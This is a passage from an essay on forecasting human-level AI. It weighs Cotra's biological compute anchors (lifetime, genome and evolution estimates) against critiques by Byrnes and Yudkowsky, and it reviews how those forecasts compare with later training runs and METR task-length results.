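Other technologies give premise 3 some support. Cotra cites a brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture. So engineers often can do what living things do, at a price. But a comparison like this can only include things that people have managed to build, which is one more case of survivorship bias. Bacteria copy themselves out of simple chemicals in about an hour, and nobody can build a machine that does so. (The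 first cell may have been a lucky accident, though, in which case it is no counterexample.)

It is also unclear which part of building an AI should be compared with evolution, and the choice changes the expected amount of computation by many orders of magnitude.

### Three ways to draw the comparison

Developers of a modern AI system write a learning program, run it for weeks or months to adjust a network's parameters, and then let people use the result. The system can also learn during use, for instance from a document a user pastes into a conversation. Natural intelligence has two obvious stages, evolution and a lifetime of learning, and people match them to these three stages in different ways.

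| Comparison | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Training | Learning during use |
| Programmers as evolution | People designing the learning program | Training |
| A mixture | Design and part of training | The rest of training, and use |

Many people who work on AI safety compare training with evolution. In both cases an automatic process with a simple measure of success shapes something complicated that nobody designed. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead compares evolution with the programmers. On this view the human genome corresponds to the code that people write, growing up corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained system. One commenter wanted the comparison to include selection among code libraries, which compete over thousands of days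 as researchers copy whatever works. This resembles natural selection, but the people who write the variations usually know what they are trying to improve.

The case for a mixture depends on how much of animals' behaviour is innate. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most of it comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and comparatively little from clever learning. A genome is too small to list every connection, so it must hold compact rules for growing a brain that learns fast. If so, training a network from random parameters corresponds partly to evolution and partly to learning within a lifetime, and Zador thought calling it evolution would be about as accurate as calling it learning.

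Byrnes argues that people learn nearly all their knowledge after birth, because the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses. After a reader objected, he conceded that counting synapses does not measure stored information, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store none. He and Zador disagree less than they seem to, because an animal can inherit a lot of behaviour without inheriting much knowledge. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth without knowing any facts about the world.

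### What each comparison implies about cost

The estimate of the computation needed for training is lowest if programmers correspond to evolution. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because machines had needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much as a person could read in 100 of these 32-year lifetimes. AlphaStar took about 10,000 lifetimes to learn StarCraft II. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a program has to learn. Cotra then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since none of them had built transformative AI, and this moved the central estimate from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

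The genome estimate keeps evolution's slow feedback but assumes the search has far fewer parameters to set. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, whereas Cotra expected an ordinary neural network of the required power to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. If the search sets one parameter per byte of the genome, needs about one test per parameter, and follows each candidate for around five years of its life at 10^16 FLOP/s, the total is about 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's fuller calculation gives 3 × 10^33 FLOP. This is far below the 10^41 FLOP for evolution mainly because it assumes a search that uses gradients, an assumption Epoch AI notes in a summary of Cotra's work.

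Cotra doubted that researchers could soon find anything as compact as a genome, and tested the idea with a comparison to mice. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, but its brain is far smaller, so a similar search for a mouse-sized model with one-hour tests should have cost only about $2.25 million. Various groups had tried to train systems that could learn a complex new game within minutes, but none had succeeded by 2020. That evidence is weaker now because DeepMind's AdA can adapt to unfamiliar tasks, though only inside its own virtual world.

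If training mixes skills that are quick to test with skills that are slow to test, the computation it needs depends on the share that are slow. Cotra calls the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change helped the "effective horizon length". Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, but the ability to learn a new profession might take years to test. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training examples goes to skills that take a second to test, the same fraction of the remainder to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. The average test lasts 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so training takes about 150,000 times as much computation in the second case.

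The table compares Cotra's central estimates with the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

| Estimate | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | one 500th |
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 20 times |
| Neural network, short tests | 10^31 | 20,000 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million times |
| Neural network, tests lasting about a year | 10^38 | 200 billion times |
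| Evolution | 10^41 | 200 trillion times |

At the H100's efficiency, 3 × 10^33 FLOP would use about 30 years of the world's electricity production. Chips a thousand times more efficient would use about ten days' worth. Success by brute force is therefore conceivable under the genome estimate but not under the evolution estimate.

Training runs have already exceeded the unadjusted lifetime figure. GPT-4's training used the equivalent of 21 lifetimes of computation and Grok 4's used 500, yet neither system could do everything an adult can. If training corresponds to growing up, then the learning programs people have written are worse than the one evolution produced, or at least need more computation to get as far. The remaining difficulty is in designing the learning program, which none of these figures measures. The comparison understates what it takes to build such a system because it omits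 the researchers' thinking, just as the lifetime estimate omits the evolution of the brain.

### Whether a search will do the designing

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on a search doing the design work, and Byrnes thinks it won't. In the view he opposes, people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the real design, and the inner algorithm is then intelligent with the outer one switched off. He expects that two of these claims may well hold, but not all three.

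One of Byrnes's reasons is that each test might take weeks or months if every candidate has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can score it. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates supplies about ten bits of information, so ten years of monthly rounds would supply about 1,200 bits, or more if recombination helped. The human genome has six billion bits. He guesses that specifying how the regions of the neocortex connect takes hundreds or low thousands of bits. A slow search might manage that within a design that people already understood, but it would have little chance of inventing a learning method that nobody had thought of.

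Byrnes adds that automated search works best on things that are quick to test and too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms are neither, since they take a long time to run and rest on a few simple principles, for example that things seen once will probably turn up again.

A commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring Clune's AI-generating algorithms, AutoML-Zero and a 2021 project by John Co-Reyes and colleagues. In that project, an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied only one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, to go into what he guessed would be thousands of lines of human code. The researchers had also made sure that their search language could express known methods. This is a good answer about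 Co-Reyes's project but a weaker one about AutoML-Zero, which evolved backpropagation in its easier test. However, AutoML-Zero's trials were far shorter than the ones Byrnes has in mind.

Other commenters pointed to GPT-3, which could often do an unfamiliar task when given a few examples, although its parameters did not change. Gradient descent had created this ability without anyone programming it in, so an outer search had already produced a learner of some sort. Training escaped the speed limit because it received a signal for every token instead of one score per lifetime. If each of the 300 billion tokens supplied even one useful bit, the total would be 50 times the information in the genome.

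Byrnes doubts that a trained network can learn enough without changing its parameters. A person studying linear algebra builds new ideas on other new ideas, and Byrnes thinks this requires lasting changes in the brain. To do the same with fixed parameters, a network would have to solve the central problem of intelligence a second time, by a different method from the one that trained it. Training might not produce this ability, because any task meant to reward learning is also easier for a system that already knows the answer. He expects developers to keep the outer algorithm running during use instead. Commenters replied that a system could write what it learns into an external memory, or that developers could update its parameters every few days.

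Last, Byrnes argues that a search that can only arrange matrix multiplications might find some roundabout way to sort a list, but the result would run far slower than an ordinary sorting program, which uses the chip's own operations directly. Neither he nor a commenter who disagreed measured the slowdown. Byrnes thinks it could be several orders of magnitude for a whole mind, while the commenter thought a well-chosen architecture could run nearly any useful algorithm with much less than a tenfold slowdown.

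The same commenter accepted that progress in learning to learn had been disappointing, but thought this only raised the number of operations a fully automatic search would probably need from about 10^28 to about 10^33. Those figures happen to be close to Cotra's adjusted lifetime estimate and her genome estimate, respectively.

### Biological figures and a different method

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects all of these estimates, whichever comparison they start from. The essay is an imaginary dialogue, and its central objection is that "the resource gets consumed differently". A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in unrelated ways. Yudkowsky thinks that they use computation in equally unrelated ways, and that people take the comparison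 of computation seriously only because they don't know how either one would use it.

In his account, the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about designing minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Biology provides a single data point for the third, and it comes from evolution, which uses no such knowledge.

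In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, which he thought enough for human-level AI. Yudkowsky credits him for the hardware forecast, since computers reached that speed in 2008. Human-level AI did not follow, though a single H100 is now about a hundred times faster than Moravec's figure. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec defends the forecast by arguing that evolution is stupid, so once people have as much computation as a brain, they should not find it hard to work out how to arrange it. This is essentially premise 3. The reply is that the computers of 1988 should then have done better at matching the agility and eyesight of spiders. Engineers had failed that test, and it is a fair test of premise 3 because, as far as we know, evolution produced spiders without any special luck.

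Defenders of the biological estimates make two main replies. The first is that the comparison with watts is unfair. If AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, and had become about as capable as insects when they used about as much power as insects, then 20 watts would be a clue worth taking seriously. Something like that has happened with computation. The second reply is that the estimates are mainly meant as upper bounds. Epoch AI calls training one enormous model an unusually brute-force approach, so the date at which it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives by any route. Defenders argue that engineers can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so they should not need more of it.

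Yudkowsky's objection works well against treating 10^41 FLOP as a prediction, but less well against treating it as an upper bound, because engineers could take a different path from evolution's and the bound would still hold if they did no worse. The figure is still a doubtful bound, however, because it depends on premise 2. The lifetime and genome estimates don't depend on premise 2, but each assumes that somebody has already found a learning program comparable to the one evolution found.

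### How the forecasts fared

Cotra combined the estimates with projections of how quickly computing would get cheaper and better. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) gives the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judged the method sound but the forecast date probably about twenty years too late.

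The largest error was in algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly researchers learn to get the same result from less computation. Cotra assumed about 30 percent a year, but later data from Epoch AI suggest about 200 percent. Together with faster growth in computation itself, this raised the growth of effective computation from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year. After five years, the higher rate gives more than 200 times as much effective computation.

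Cotra's main evidence was a study of how much computation it took to match a 2012 image classifier. That amount halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year, and Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Alexander explains that progress is slower on an old, easy target than at the frontier, where researchers have more room to improve. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model and got a prediction of human-level AI by 2030.

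This is a point in favour of treating computation as a useful measure, but hardly one for the comparison with evolution. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so that deleting all of them except a brain-sized network with tests of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Somebody could have removed evolution from the model entirely and got about the same answer. (Alexander also gives the evolution estimate as 10^45 FLOP, whereas Cotra's figure was 10^41.)

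The new growth rates also allow a rough check on the lifetime estimate. All of Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020. If methods improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP using 2020 methods, roughly ten times the adjusted lifetime estimate. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed yet. This is only mild evidence against the lifetime comparison, because Cotra gave even odds that 10^28 FLOP would be too little even if the comparison was right.

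Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks that had not happened by 2026. The biggest change was that, from about 2024, developers let models do much more computation while working on a problem, which Alexander considers too small a change to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky also doubted that scaling up the GPT design would get much beyond GPT-3. Systems have since gone far beyond it, but developers also changed the design and the training, so his prediction has not been tested exactly. He was right that people who relied on Cotra's median were expecting AI too late. He had argued that either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones, and so far existing methods seem to be succeeding early.

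### What birds told engineers

Moravec's comparison with flight has a similar weakness. Birds proved that flight was possible, and soaring birds showed that a rigid wing can hold up a heavy body without flapping. Byrnes points out that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds. But studying birds could not show anyone how to build a light engine or when powered flight would arrive. Yudkowsky notes that some people announced powered flight decades too early, while others, two years before it happened, thought it was 50 years away.

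Measurements of birds could be useful to an aircraft designer because birds and aeroplanes both stay up by pushing air down, and the same physical law relates weight, wing area and speed in both. A figure from nature constrains a machine when such a law covers both. Researchers have found regular relationships between the computation used to train a particular type of neural network and how well it performs, but nobody has a law that covers both networks and brains. Without one, the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain is at best weak evidence of how much computation an intelligent machine would need.

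The 10^41 FLOP corresponds to the number of birds that lived and died while flight evolved, and no law of aerodynamics makes that number relevant to the Wright brothers. If flight is the right comparison, it supports the possibility of human-level AI and is somewhat encouraging about the computation needed to run it, but it gives no reason to think that the computation used in evolution's search is much of a guide to how much engineers will need for theirs.

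Engineers designed the first flying machines by hand, and Byrnes argues that they will design AI the same way. Researchers also design walking robots and artificial photosynthesis by hand, using automated search only for narrow questions such as which molecule to put in a particular spot. A commenter objected that machine learning differs from these fields because it already relies on enormous automated searches and owes its early successes to them. Byrnes largely accepted this. Flight is therefore a poor guide to how people will build AI, since aircraft designers in 1903 had no equivalent of gradient descent.

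### Systems that learned from evolved minds

The language models trained in this way are now very capable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it cannot measure reliably beyond that with its current tasks. Developers have since released stronger models.

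Alexander argues from earlier METR results that Cotra's estimate based on short tests was too low, because systems can already do tasks that last more than a few seconds but have not transformed the world. But METR measures how long a finished system can work, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long developers must wait for feedback during training. A system that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can do two days' work is evidence that long tasks do not always need long tests. Developers also use reinforcement learning on longer tasks, which weakens this evidence, but it still points towards the lower end of Cotra's range of compute estimates.

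It also counts against the stronger doubts about whether a system can learn without changing its parameters. A system can evidently make substantial progress on one problem by keeping notes and reusing its own intermediate results. Byrnes would require it to master a new science over several months, which is a harder test than a 16-hour task.

Language models fit none of the three comparisons neatly, because they learn from text that people wrote. A child also learns from other people, so in that respect training resembles growing up. But no child reads 300 billion tokens, and children learn to see, move and handle objects before they can read. Training also differs from evolution's search, which had no examples to imitate.

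Writing GPT-3's training text may have taken far more computation, done in human brains, than training the model did. The text's 300 billion tokens are roughly 200 billion words. Typing them at a word a second would take 2 × 10^11 seconds, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP if a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP by Alexander's figure, around 2,000 times less. The estimate for human brains leaves out the time people spent learning and thinking before they typed, but it overstates the useful computation during typing, because brains do much else at the same time.

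Even so, all human thought has involved far less computation than evolution. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At 10^24 FLOP each, which is an overestimate because many died young, their brains performed 10^35 FLOP in total, a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. Nearly all the computation in that figure took place in animals that left no writings. Engineers have skipped that computation by starting from its results, but doing so does not tell us how often an evolutionary search succeeds.

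Human writing also lets engineers avoid a problem that probably delayed our ancestors. Byrnes describes it as a chicken-and-egg problem, because early humans gained nothing from sharing ideas unless others were already listening, and had no reason to listen until others shared ideas. A brain capable of science might have been of little use until there was a culture to learn from. If that explains part of the wait for civilisation, then some of evolution's difficulty had nothing to do with designing a brain.

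The success of language models gives much more direct support than premise 3 does to the conclusion that human-level AI is coming soon. Engineers have a far better record than they did when Chalmers wrote in 2010. But that record does not confirm premise 3, because engineers who start from human text have not had to solve all the problems that evolution solved. Each advance also leaves fewer people for the argument from problem difficulty to persuade, because it gives people more reason to expect engineers to succeed whether or not evolution was lucky.

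The argument would matter again if progress stalled. Suppose language models became good assistants in every field but could never learn a new one as a person does. Text mostly records what people concluded and contains little about how their brains learned to reach those conclusions, so developers might have to search for the missing ability without examples to copy. They would then want to know whether evolution had needed luck to find it, and the evolutionary estimates would again be among the few guides to how much computation the search could take.
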